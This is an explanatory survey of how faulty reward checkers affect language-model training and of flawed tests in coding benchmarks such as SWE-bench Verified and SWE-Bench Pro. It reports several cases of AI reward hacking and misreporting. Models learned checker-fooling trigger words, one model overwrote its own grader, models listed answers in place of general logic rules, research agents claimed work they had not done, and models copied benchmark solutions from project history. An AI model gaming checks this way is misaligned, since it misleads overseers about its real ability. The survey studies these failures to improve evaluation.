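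Research papers are harder to grade than either proofs or objects. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) describes a benchmark in which scientists at US national laboratories each proposed a follow-up to their own work and listed conditions that any acceptable paper must meet. Nine AI agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 met all the conditions. Of these, 114 also failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent hadn't done or reported numbers that contradicted its records. Such conditions are more useful for rejecting papers than for approving them, because the list may be incomplete.

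## Training a model against a checker that makes mistakes

When a benchmark's answer key is wrong, its developers can correct it and regrade every model. Training is harder to undo because the model has already changed in response to the wrong verdicts. Some checker errors only slow a model's learning, while others teach it to abandon the task. The checker's error rates before training don't reliably show which will happen.

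### How errors weaken the training signal

The training method described in the opening section gives each answer an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Without the tiny constant, the formula is $A_i = (r_i - \bar{r})/\sigma$. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

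Suppose the checker accepts wrong answers at a rate $a$ and rejects right ones at a rate $b$. Suppose also that its errors are random, meaning that they depend only on whether the answer is right. A right answer then earns $1-b$ on average, and a wrong one earns $a$. If a share $p$ of the model's answers to a question are right, the average reward is

$$p(1-b) + (1-p)a = a + pJ, \qquad \text{where } J = 1 - a - b$$

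Subtracting this average leaves $J(1-p)$ for a right answer and $-Jp$ for a wrong one. With a perfect checker, $J = 1$ and these values are $1-p$ and $-p$, so random errors shrink the signal to $J$ times its size. Dividing by $\sigma$ then changes its size again, but not its sign.

If four answers in a group of eight are right, a perfect checker gives rewards with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so each right answer gets +1 and each wrong one −1. A checker with $a = b = 0.25$ accepts three of the right answers and one of the wrong ones. That is still four in all, so each accepted answer gets +1 and each rejected one −1. The right answers now average (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5 and the wrong ones −0.5, so the gap between them falls from 2 to 1, as $J = 0.5$ implies. Training pushes one right answer down and one wrong answer up, but random errors affect different answers each time, so they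 largely cancel out over many groups.

If the checker accepted two right and two wrong answers, $J$ would be zero, and right and wrong answers would each average zero. If it accepted one right answer and three wrong ones, $J$ would be −0.5, and training would make right answers less probable.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived in *Rate or Fate?* that, over a long training run, the share of right answers should approach 100% if $J$ is above zero, though more slowly than with a perfect checker. If $J$ is zero, the share should drift without improving, and if $J$ is negative, it should fall towards zero. The model must give a right answer at least occasionally, or training has nothing to reinforce. The prediction also assumes that developers don't penalise the model for moving away from its starting version, though they often do. With such a penalty, accuracy settles at a level that depends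 on $J$, and longer training can't fully recover the lost accuracy.

To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with three billion parameters, on about 10,000 Python problems. They ran unit tests on its programs and randomly changed some of the verdicts. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems on its first attempt.

| False-positive rate $a$ | False-negative rate $b$ | $J$ | Problems solved after training |
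|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20.8% |

The sign of $J$ predicted the direction in every case. But the runs stopped after 1,410 steps, so they don't show whether the models with noisy rewards would eventually have caught up.

The two rows with $J = 0.3$ differ because $J$ is divided by $\sigma$. On a problem that the model solves 12.8% of the time, the gap between right and wrong answers, $J/\sigma$, is 1.56 if all the errors are false negatives and 0.68 if they are all false positives. Frequent false positives make the rewards vary more without adding any information. In groups of eight the difference is smaller, because a checker that rejects most right answers often accepts nothing in a group, and the model learns nothing from that group.

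### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The derivation treats $a$ and $b$ as constants, but real checkers usually err for a reason, such as a missing rule for units. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error systematic if it depends on some feature of the question or answer beyond whether the answer is right. A model can learn to produce or avoid that feature, which changes the checker's error rates during training.

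The researchers studied this with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can always determine the right answer. They put one chosen error at a time into the checker and trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps. Training used only the faulty checker's verdicts, but the researchers also tracked true accuracy. The table shows accuracy on 500 new sums. Before training, the models got 20.6% and 16.2% right.

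| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of the right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula layout | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
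| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random checker errors did little harm to Qwen. Egashira and colleagues describe the effect of such errors as a delay, but OLMo was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps with a checker that rejected half of its correct answers. A checker that rejected a common answer layout did almost no harm because the models learned to use another layout.

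The two trigger words, which make the checker accept any answer that contains them, had very different effects. A model can write "Certainly!" and still do the sum correctly. As training made the word more common, more groups had all their answers accepted (four out of four in this experiment). Every advantage in such a group is zero, so learning stopped and accuracy stayed near the level it had reached by then.

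When the word "python" appeared, the models answered differently. They wrote a short program and made up its output, because they couldn't run code. For the sum above, one trained model gave about −33, while the right answer is 79.637.

Suppose a group contains one such answer and three worked in the ordinary way, only one of which is right. The checker accepts the code answer and the right one, so each gets an advantage of +1, and the other two get −1. The three ordinary answers average −0.33, so training shifts the model towards writing code, even though only the ordinary method produced a right answer. Once all the answers contain code, they all earn a reward of 1, and nothing in the rewards moves the model back towards the ordinary method.

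$J$ was high at the start because few wrong answers contained the word. Once every wrong answer contained it, $a$ was 1 and $J$ was 0. Someone who had measured the checker only before training would have thought it was nearly perfect.

To predict which triggers cause a collapse, Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's conditional advantage. They take the answers that contain the trigger, calculate the advantages that a perfect checker would have given them, and average the results:

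$$C = \frac{A^*_1 + A^*_2 + \dots + A^*_n}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers containing the trigger, and $A^*_1$ to $A^*_n$ are their advantages under a perfect checker. A positive value means answers with the trigger tend to be better than average. The researchers then trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of these runs show the pattern.

| Trigger phrase | Answers containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training | What the model learned |
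|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | To repeat the instructions without answering |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% | To use the phrase while adding correctly |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% | To use the phrase while adding correctly |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | To answer correctly without the phrase |

A phrase that goes with bad answers causes a collapse only if the model already uses it often enough. Otherwise, as the model gets better at sums, answers with the phrase do worse by comparison, and the phrase disappears before it does much harm. Training on right answers makes a phrase that goes with good answers more common, even if it is rare at first.

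The error did far less harm when the trigger word, "python", made the checker accept an answer with only 50% probability. The models stopped exploiting the word, and training was close to normal. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a conditional advantage that was too low. But conditional advantage depends on a perfect checker's verdicts, so its starting value is the same no matter how often the trigger works.

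Comparing average rewards explains this better. Ordinary answers earn an average reward equal to their accuracy. If code answers are almost always wrong and the trigger works half the time, they earn about 0.5, which is more than ordinary answers earn only until those are right more than half the time. The models passed that point before code had taken over. When the trigger works 80% of the time, ordinary answers have to be right more than about 80% of the time to earn more. In that run, Qwen seemed at first to be collapsing, then began to recover after about 100 steps. A trigger that always works earns 1, which ordinary answers can't beat however accurate they become.

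A checker with a lower error rate can produce a worse model. If the right answer is 100, a checker with a 10% tolerance accepts anything from 90 to 110. Egashira and colleagues also tested a checker that accepts errors on only one side, such as 100 to 110. It accepts fewer wrong answers at first, but OLMo did clearly worse when trained with it, probably because the rewards consistently pushed its answers in one direction.

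False negatives were less dangerous, even when they were extreme. One checker rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected nearly everything. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive words that caused errors in the language detector. Both then improved at sums, because they still needed a right answer to earn a reward.

Using a perfect checker every tenth step turned the plateaus into delays, but preventing the collapse required using one every second step. In most cases the models kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work. That is acceptable for sums, but it would be a nuisance if users disliked the trigger.

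The experiment used planted errors in an easy task, and the results depended heavily on the models' existing habits. A version of Qwen2.5 already trained as an assistant never wrote "python" during the experiment, so that error did not harm it. But the same pattern of delay, plateau and collapse also appeared in a 32-billion-parameter model and in repeated runs of the small models.

### Why studies of wrong rewards disagree

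Some researchers report that a model can learn well from very unreliable rewards, while others report that even a few wrong labels harm learning. The results differ mostly because the researchers tested different kinds of error.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reversed the rewards for a chosen share of questions. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a set of 500 competition problems when 40% of questions had reversed rewards, compared with 75.9% when none did. At 40%, $a$ and $b$ are both 0.4, so $J$ is 0.2 and the model should still learn. At 50%, where $J$ is zero, the model didn't learn. The theory doesn't explain why Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where $J$ is 0.4.

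Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and sometimes reversed the verdicts on every answer in a group, which reverses the sign of every advantage in that group. If this happens with probability $f$, the average advantage is $1-2f$ times its correct value, or 60% of it when $f$ is 20%. At rates up to 20%, the score on new problems stayed within one percentage point of the score with correct verdicts. The true effect at 20% could be anywhere from a 2.9-point loss to a 1.8-point gain, so the experiment doesn't establish that this much error is harmless.

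Reversing verdicts one answer at a time lowered scores more than reversing them for whole groups. At a 10% error rate, Qwen3 8B's best score was 0.864 with individual errors and 0.891 with group errors, compared with 0.900 with no errors. The lowest figure is based on only two runs, but a difference in this direction makes sense. When all eight answers in a group are right, the model learns nothing from a checker that accepts them all or rejects them all, but a checker that wrongly rejects just one gives that answer an advantage of −2.65.

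The paper's title is also broader than some of its results support. The best score was 0.871 when a 30-billion-parameter model predicted the outcome of each test instead of a program running it, and 0.704 when a 4-billion-parameter model did. These are single runs, and the two models differed in more than their error rates, but the smaller one was evidently not a good enough judge.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested wrong answer keys instead of random verdicts. They replaced correct answers in the key with wrong ones that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had given to the same questions, then trained that model on them. When 10% of the answers in the key were wrong, accuracy was on average 1.5 points lower than after training on correct answers. When all of them were wrong, it was 9.8 points lower.

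A wrong answer key produces the same error every time the question comes up, so the errors don't average out. The model was also already inclined to make these mistakes. It received a 149% higher average reward from the wrong keys than from the correct ones, and training strengthened its old errors while it tried fewer alternatives. Five existing methods for coping with unreliable rewards didn't help much. One of them, which corrects for known error rates, failed to recover the loss even when the researchers gave it the true rates.

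A key that is always wrong has $b = 1$, so $J = -a$, and the theory predicts that accuracy should fall to zero. Instead, a model trained with such a key did about as well as one rewarded just for putting an answer in a box. The theory describes what happens to answers on a training question, and some of what the model learned there, such as the expected format, probably still helped on new questions. Keys made of random numbers were worse, lowering accuracy by 6.7 to 27.8 points from its starting level.

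*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) notes that a wrong label affects training only if the model can produce a matching answer. This helps explain why the model's own mistakes are harmful as labels, although the result for random numbers suggests that even rare matches can matter. Tolerance also varies by model and subject. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used each model's most frequent wrong answer as the false label. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% wrong labels in mathematics and science but did worse at 50% on graph problems, as did Llama models. On mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost equally fast whatever the share of wrong labels, so the reward curve did not show that the model was learning wrong answers.

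Zhu and Kang also tested errors that people had made. They checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions that a model must translate into database queries, and corrected mistakes in 372. Five models trained on the original examples were 5.7–12.1% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. No change to the training method worked as well as correcting the labels, although correcting them is slow.

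Training doesn't always make a checker's naturally occurring false positives more common. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi studied unit tests that accept some wrong programs. They report that these errors raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20, and that false acceptances didn't increase over 800 steps. Each weak test applied only to its own problem, and the models apparently found no trick that worked on many tests.

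### A logic checker that accepted lists

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found an exploitable error that nobody had planted. The section on mathematics mentions this case, in which models listed examples instead of finding a rule. Each task describes some trains and their cars and states which trains go east and which go west. The model must find a short logical rule that explains the difference.

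Suppose train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car", but a model can also answer "train0 goes east". The original checker applies the answer to the given trains and compares the resulting directions with the correct ones. Both answers put only train0 in the eastbound group, so both pass, but the second can't be used to classify any other train.

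The stricter checker first renames every train and car but keeps their colours and other properties. If train0 becomes t1 and train1 becomes t2, the rule about red cars still classifies t1 as eastbound and t2 as not. The list mentions only train0, which no longer exists, so it fails. An answer that passes the original check but fails after the renaming depends on the names. The method needs only the model's answer, so it also works on models whose reasoning is hidden.

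The check caught some answers that a reader might have missed. One looked like a general rule about which cars a train has, but its conditions only listed particular cars by name.

The researchers gave each model 1,000 tasks. GPT-5 nano used such shortcuts on 368 of them, including 184 of the 250 hardest, while the larger GPT-5 used them on only four. GPT-5 mini used none at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the middle one and more than 80 at the highest. Models that hadn't been trained with automatic checkers, such as GPT-4o, used none. OpenAI doesn't publish its training methods, so the researchers had to presume which of its models had been trained this way. Several checker-trained models also used no shortcuts, including OLMo-3 32B, but its successor OLMo-3.1 32B, which had more of the same training, used 13.

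These comparisons can't show that the checker caused the behaviour, because the models differ in other ways. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model, one with the original checker and one with the stricter one. In the run trained with the original checker, the two checkers' rewards began to diverge after about 250 steps and were 3.5 points apart on a scale of ten by step 500. The original checker's reward was still rising, but performance on the real task had stalled. In the run trained with the stricter checker, the gap stayed near zero.

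There was just one run of each kind, but the copies differed only in the checker, and the result fits the account of exploitable errors above. On a hard task, a list is much easier to produce than a rule and earns the same reward. The stricter checker removes that option by testing a property that a real rule must have.

The renaming doesn't catch every bad rule. A model could describe each eastbound train by its colours and shapes and join the descriptions with "or". If no westbound train matched, this rule would still pass after any change of names, but it would be as useless as a list of names. Trying the rule on trains the model hasn't seen would be a good second check.

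Models have exploited other graders in training. Gupta and Joshi describe a model judge that accepted certain stock opening phrases. After training, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of one such phrase. With another judge, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. In a third case, the model could overwrite the program that graded its code. It learned to do this in 99.9% of its attempts, and only 1.2% of its programs were correct.

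All three would have looked like successes to someone who saw only the reward. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend reporting a trusted measure of correctness alongside the reward, and measuring the checker's error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. If the reward and the trusted measure diverge, someone should read the answers the checker accepted. This can take little effort, because an answer that exploits the checker is often easy to recognise.

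### Gains from random rewards

A reward decided by a coin toss has $a = b = 0.5$, so $J$ is zero and the model should learn nothing. But in 2025, researchers reported that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on the 500 competition problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi recount that Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, and that Qwen's gains largely disappeared on a 2025 competition whose problems were newer than the model.

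One explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, Qwen reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) then trained Qwen on newly generated calculations. Qwen's performance improved steadily with correct rewards, was unstable with random rewards, and collapsed with reversed rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training on meaningless rewards makes the model recall memorized answers instead of working them out.

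The researchers who reported the gains explained them differently. Training algorithms use clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability, in proportion to its current probability. With a 20% limit, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, while one with 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Clipping could therefore strengthen whatever a model already tends to do. Qwen often wrote its mathematical reasoning in the style of code, which seems to have worked well for it.

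*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both accounts. It argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's answers are, and that the problems it used for training don't appear among Qwen's listed sources. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also found gains from random rewards on some logic tasks. It concludes that a model tolerates bad rewards on tasks it is already good at, whether or not it has seen the problems before.

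The most recent experiment, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), gave a model strings of random tokens as training questions and rewarded its answers at random. The model's accuracy after training differed greatly depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The rewards contained no information about correctness in either case, so the instruction must have made the difference. The paper suggests that the instruction prompts useful behaviour the model already has, and that some of the random updates happen to reinforce this behaviour.

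More than one of these explanations could be true. Memorised problems best explain why the gains disappeared on newer tests, but they can't easily explain the experiment with random strings. Part of the original debate also rested on faulty data. The same 2025 study had reported that training on wrong labels worked nearly as well as training on right ones, but Zhu and Kang found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong labels were correct.

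A random checker is still not useful, since the gains appear to come from abilities or answers the model already had. A rising score is therefore weak evidence that a checker works, especially if it comes from one model family on an old benchmark. Developers can test a checker by training a second copy of the model with random rewards and comparing both copies on problems newer than the model.

### Learning only from failed checks

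Many checks are much more reliable when they reject an answer than when they accept one. A program that fails a sound unit test has a bug, while one that passes may have a bug the test misses. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured this on answers from Qwen3-4B before training. Public unit tests never rejected a correct program, but 21% to 65% of the programs they accepted were wrong, depending on the benchmark. For a set of logic puzzles with a partial check, 73% of accepted answers were wrong.

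The method therefore makes rejected answers less probable and does not directly reward accepted ones. The penalty on a rejected answer shrinks once the answer has become less probable than it was under the starting model. This keeps the model from changing without limit to avoid its past failures.

The method also scales how strongly it pushes down failed answers by the share of the group that passed. If three of eight answers pass, ordinary training gives each of those three an advantage of +1.29, whether or not it is correct. The new method leaves those three alone and pushes down the five that failed at 3/8 of full strength. If all eight fail, it does nothing, because the group has no passing answer to indicate what a better one would look like.

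The researchers compared the methods by how often a model solved a problem at least once in 16 attempts. Averaged over five benchmarks of code, logic and mathematics, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 46.9% to 48.9% with ordinary training and to 52.9% with the new method. For Qwen3-8B, the corresponding figures were 44.9%, 48.3% and 52.1%. This measure favours methods that keep a model's answers varied, so the gain on a single attempt could be different.

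Training a model only on its failures makes it less likely to exploit the checker's false positives, but it still can. Training never directly lowers the probability of a wrong answer that always passes, so that probability can rise as other answers become less likely. If all the model's wrong answers come to pass the checker, training has no failures left to use.

Training only on rejections also depends on the rejections being right. This is a reasonable assumption for public unit tests, but the audits described earlier found that the answer checkers used in mathematics reject many right answers. Training on those rejections would make the model less likely to give the right answers, so the false negatives would have to be fixed first.

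## Unit tests in the SWE-bench coding benchmarks

Developers usually write a unit test with one particular program in mind, so it may reject a different program that works just as well. This has often happened in SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks that grade AI agents with tests taken from real software projects. The same tests also accept many programs that don't fully work.

### How a bug report becomes a graded task

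SWE-bench takes its tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Users report problems as issues, and developers propose code changes as pull requests. A project's maintainers review each pull request and merge it into the project if they approve. The benchmark's creators collected merged pull requests that resolved an issue and added or changed tests.

*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) explains that in each task the model receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the developer's fix, known as the gold patch, or the tests that will grade it. The model writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code, and a program applies it and runs two sets of tests. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the gold patch, so they check whether the bug is gone. The pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after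 the gold patch is applied, so they check whether the model has broken anything. The model's patch must pass every test in both sets.

Suppose a program splits restaurant bills, and a user complains that it divides 100 cents among three people as 33, 33 and 33, leaving a cent unpaid. The developer changes the code so that people at the top of the list each pay one leftover cent. The new fail-to-pass test requires 100 cents to be split into exactly 34, 33 and 33. An existing pass-to-pass test requires 90 cents to be split into 30, 30 and 30. Two models then write their own patches.

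| Patch | Shares of 100 cents | Shares of 200 cents | Does it work? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer: leftover cents go to the top of the list | 34, 33, 33 | 67, 67, 66 | Yes | Accepted |
| Model A: leftover cents go to the bottom of the list | 33, 33, 34 | 66, 67, 67 | Yes | Rejected |
| Model B: the first person pays one extra cent if any are left over | 34, 33, 33 | 67, 66, 66 | No, a cent is missing | Accepted |

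The issue doesn't say who should pay the extra cent, so Model A's patch solves the user's problem, but it fails the test, which accepts only the developer's choice. Model B's patch gives wrong results whenever two cents are left over, but no test uses such an amount. A better test would try several amounts and check that the shares add up to the total and differ by at most one cent. It would accept Model A's patch and reject Model B's. The developer had little reason to write such a test, since the original was good enough to protect their own fix.

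### More tests for HumanEval

Researchers first measured the effect of weak tests on much simpler tasks. HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python problems with an average of 9.6 tests each. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), Liu, Xia and colleagues used a system called EvalPlus to raise the average to 764.1. ChatGPT wrote some difficult inputs for each problem, and a program made many more by altering them, for example by adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list. EvalPlus then ran each model's program and the reference solution on the same inputs and compared the results.

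Adding tests can only lower a pass rate. Across 26 models, the rates fell by up to 19.3–28.9%, depending on how many attempts each model had. The ranking also changed, with two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests beating it on the extended ones.

In one problem, the program must return the elements that two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's program sorted them but then converted the result to a set, which doesn't preserve order. The numbers happened to come out in the right order on the original inputs, but not on an added test in which both lists were 6, 8, 1.

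Liu and colleagues also cut the new collection from hundreds of tests per problem to about 16, and the smaller set was almost as good at catching wrong programs. But the method depends on the reference solutions, and some of HumanEval's were wrong. Adding tests also doesn't help when the original tests reject a correct program.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

In 2024 OpenAI tried to remove unfair tasks from the original SWE-bench. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks, with three people checking each one, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The research organisation Epoch AI gives the number of reviewers as 93 on its benchmark page, *SWE-bench Verified*.

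Brand and Denain, writing for Epoch AI in June 2025, estimated that 5–10% of the remaining tasks were faulty. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading agents had solved, and judged 14 invalid because the description was unclear or the tests were too restrictive. Applying the same rate to all 85 gives about 6% of the benchmark, and applying it also to tasks that only one or two agents had solved gives 10%. They judged strictly to get an upper limit, but looked mainly for tasks that a good agent would unfairly fail.

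OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a larger audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

OpenAI chose tasks that a good model often failed, and flawed questions are more common among those, as they were in the physics benchmarks, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The audit shows that at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or about 16%, are faulty, which is still well above Brand and Denain's upper estimate. Some of the other 362 tasks may also be faulty, particularly those with tests that accept incorrect solutions, which an audit of a model's failures would tend to miss.

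In 49 of the audited tasks, the tests required details of the developer's solution that the description didn't mention. For example, one issue is a request for pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, to use type hints, which are notes about what kind of data a variable holds. The developer's solution added a function named `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. A patch that solves the issue with a function of any other name fails before the tests check its output.

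In another 26 tasks, the tests covered work that the description left out. One pull request had fixed three bugs in a mathematical function, but the benchmark's description came from only one of the three bug reports. Models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven tasks had miscellaneous faults.

A model can pass such tests if it remembers the developer's solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a setting called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote that the web framework Django might have added this setting around version 4.1. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of original fixes from memory. Passing these tasks therefore mostly suggests that a model has seen the answer, rather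 than that it can program. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro, developed by Scale AI, has longer tasks in several programming languages. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the company's recommendation of the benchmark. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to July 8, 2026, less than five months after OpenAI made the recommendation.

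The audit began with an automatic filter that examined each task's instructions, its tests and models' attempts to solve it. The filter flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents explored each project's code, ran the tests and studied how models had failed. They repeated this several times per task, and a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. In the other review, five experienced engineers examined each task and formed an opinion before seeing the automatic analysis.

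The review with agents found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). Both reviews sorted the faults into four kinds, which don't all affect scores in the same direction.

| Fault | Effect on the grade |
|---|---|
| Overly strict tests require details that the prompt doesn't specify | Working patches fail |
| An underspecified prompt omits requirements that the tests enforce and nobody could reasonably infer | Patches that do everything the prompt asks fail |
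| Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature | Incomplete patches pass |
| A misleading prompt points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | Patches that follow the prompt fail |

The engineers agreed with the agents' choice of category in 74% of cases, and they assigned several faults to one task more often than the agents did. The two groups differed most over low-coverage tests, the engineers' most common issue, which the engineers identified in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. An agent can find an overly strict test by looking at a reasonable patch that failed. A missing test is harder to notice because someone first has to think of the untested behaviour.

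A model can pass some broken tasks. One that scores 80.3% fails about 144 of the 731 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 that the agents' review called broken. It may have guessed a hidden requirement or written an incomplete patch that passed weak tests. Removing the broken tasks could therefore raise or lower its score. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag, so the true number of broken tasks may be higher.

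According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models passed by copying solutions from the projects' version history instead of solving the tasks. Better tests would not catch this, because the copied solutions are correct. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI prevents such copying by deleting all history after the issue's date and cutting off network access.

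### Wrong patches that pass

OpenAI's audits mostly started from tasks that models had failed, while other researchers have started from patches that passed and looked for errors in them. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, a 2025 study, calls a patch plausible if it passes the benchmark's checks, whether or not it is correct. *UTBoost* (2025) used additional tests and found 169 patches on SWE-bench Verified that the benchmark had wrongly accepted. The corrections changed 11 of the 45 places on the benchmark's leaderboard. *UTBoost* also repaired the program that reads the test results, so weak tests may not have caused all 169 errors.

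In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) searched for weak tests more aggressively. A language model first wrote tests for the parts of the code that each fix affects, including lines that the original tests never ran. It then wrote deliberately faulty versions of the gold patch that could still pass the original tests. When a faulty version also passed the new tests, the model wrote another test to reject it.

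The method strengthened the tests for about half of the 500 tasks, whereas UTBoost had done so for only ten. Yu and colleagues then regraded 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 leading agents, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. On a sample of 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the method strengthened the tests for a similar share, even though agents scored far lower on that benchmark at the time, so a harder benchmark doesn't necessarily have better tests.

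Some of these rejections are disputable. In one Django task, developers changed how Django passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The gold patch converts the password to text first. The original tests used only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. All 25 fail a new test that uses a password stored as a number. Yu and colleagues call the patches wrong, but the issue as they summarise it doesn't mention numeric passwords. An OpenAI auditor might say that the new test enforces a requirement the description left out.

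Yu and colleagues tried to avoid this problem. They used a language model to look for new tests that depended too closely on the gold patch and loosen them, and they had three models vote on whether each altered patch was really faulty. But model judges therefore helped decide what the tests should require, and their mistakes could end up in the tests.

OpenAI found tests that reject working patches, which makes scores too low, while Yu and colleagues found tests that accept faulty ones, which makes the same scores too high. These errors may partly cancel in an average, but they don't cancel for any single task, and they affect agents differently. A lead of a few points on the leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that one agent programs better than another.

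### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers

A patch can do what the issue asks and still be unfit to merge, because maintainers also want code that others can read, test and maintain. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches and judged that none could be merged without more work.

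| Problem in the patch | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or incorrect | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Faulty formatting or type labels | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

These percentages are rough because the last column covers only four patches. Still, every patch that failed the tests had a real functional fault, compared with only one that passed. The two groups otherwise looked similar, which is unsurprising because the tests check only what the code does. METR estimated that the passing patches would take 26 minutes to fix on average. The original developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours per issue, so the agent's work could still have been useful.

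A larger study by METR (2026) used SWE-bench Verified itself, with project maintainers as reviewers instead of METR's own staff. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by five models without being told whether a person or an AI had written them. For comparison, they also reviewed 47 of the original human patches and accepted only 68% of them, although all 47 had previously been merged.

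Maintainers' approval is therefore an imperfect measure too. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model whose patches maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. After this adjustment, scores based on maintainers' decisions were about 24 percentage points below those based on tests, compared with about 35 points without it. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. The adjustment is uncertain because it is based on only 47 patches, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty.

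The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style, which the tests were never meant to measure. They rejected others for failing to resolve the issue or for breaking other code, which tests should catch. Better tests would therefore close only part of the gap.

METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, and they found a valid patch for only one of the 27 issues involved. This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding that at least 16% of tasks have unfair tests. OpenAI's engineers asked whether a test could reject a working patch, while METR's maintainers asked whether they would merge a particular patch that had failed. A task with an unfair test can still receive only bad patches, and a maintainer might turn down a working patch because of its style. METR's sample was also small and covered only three projects.

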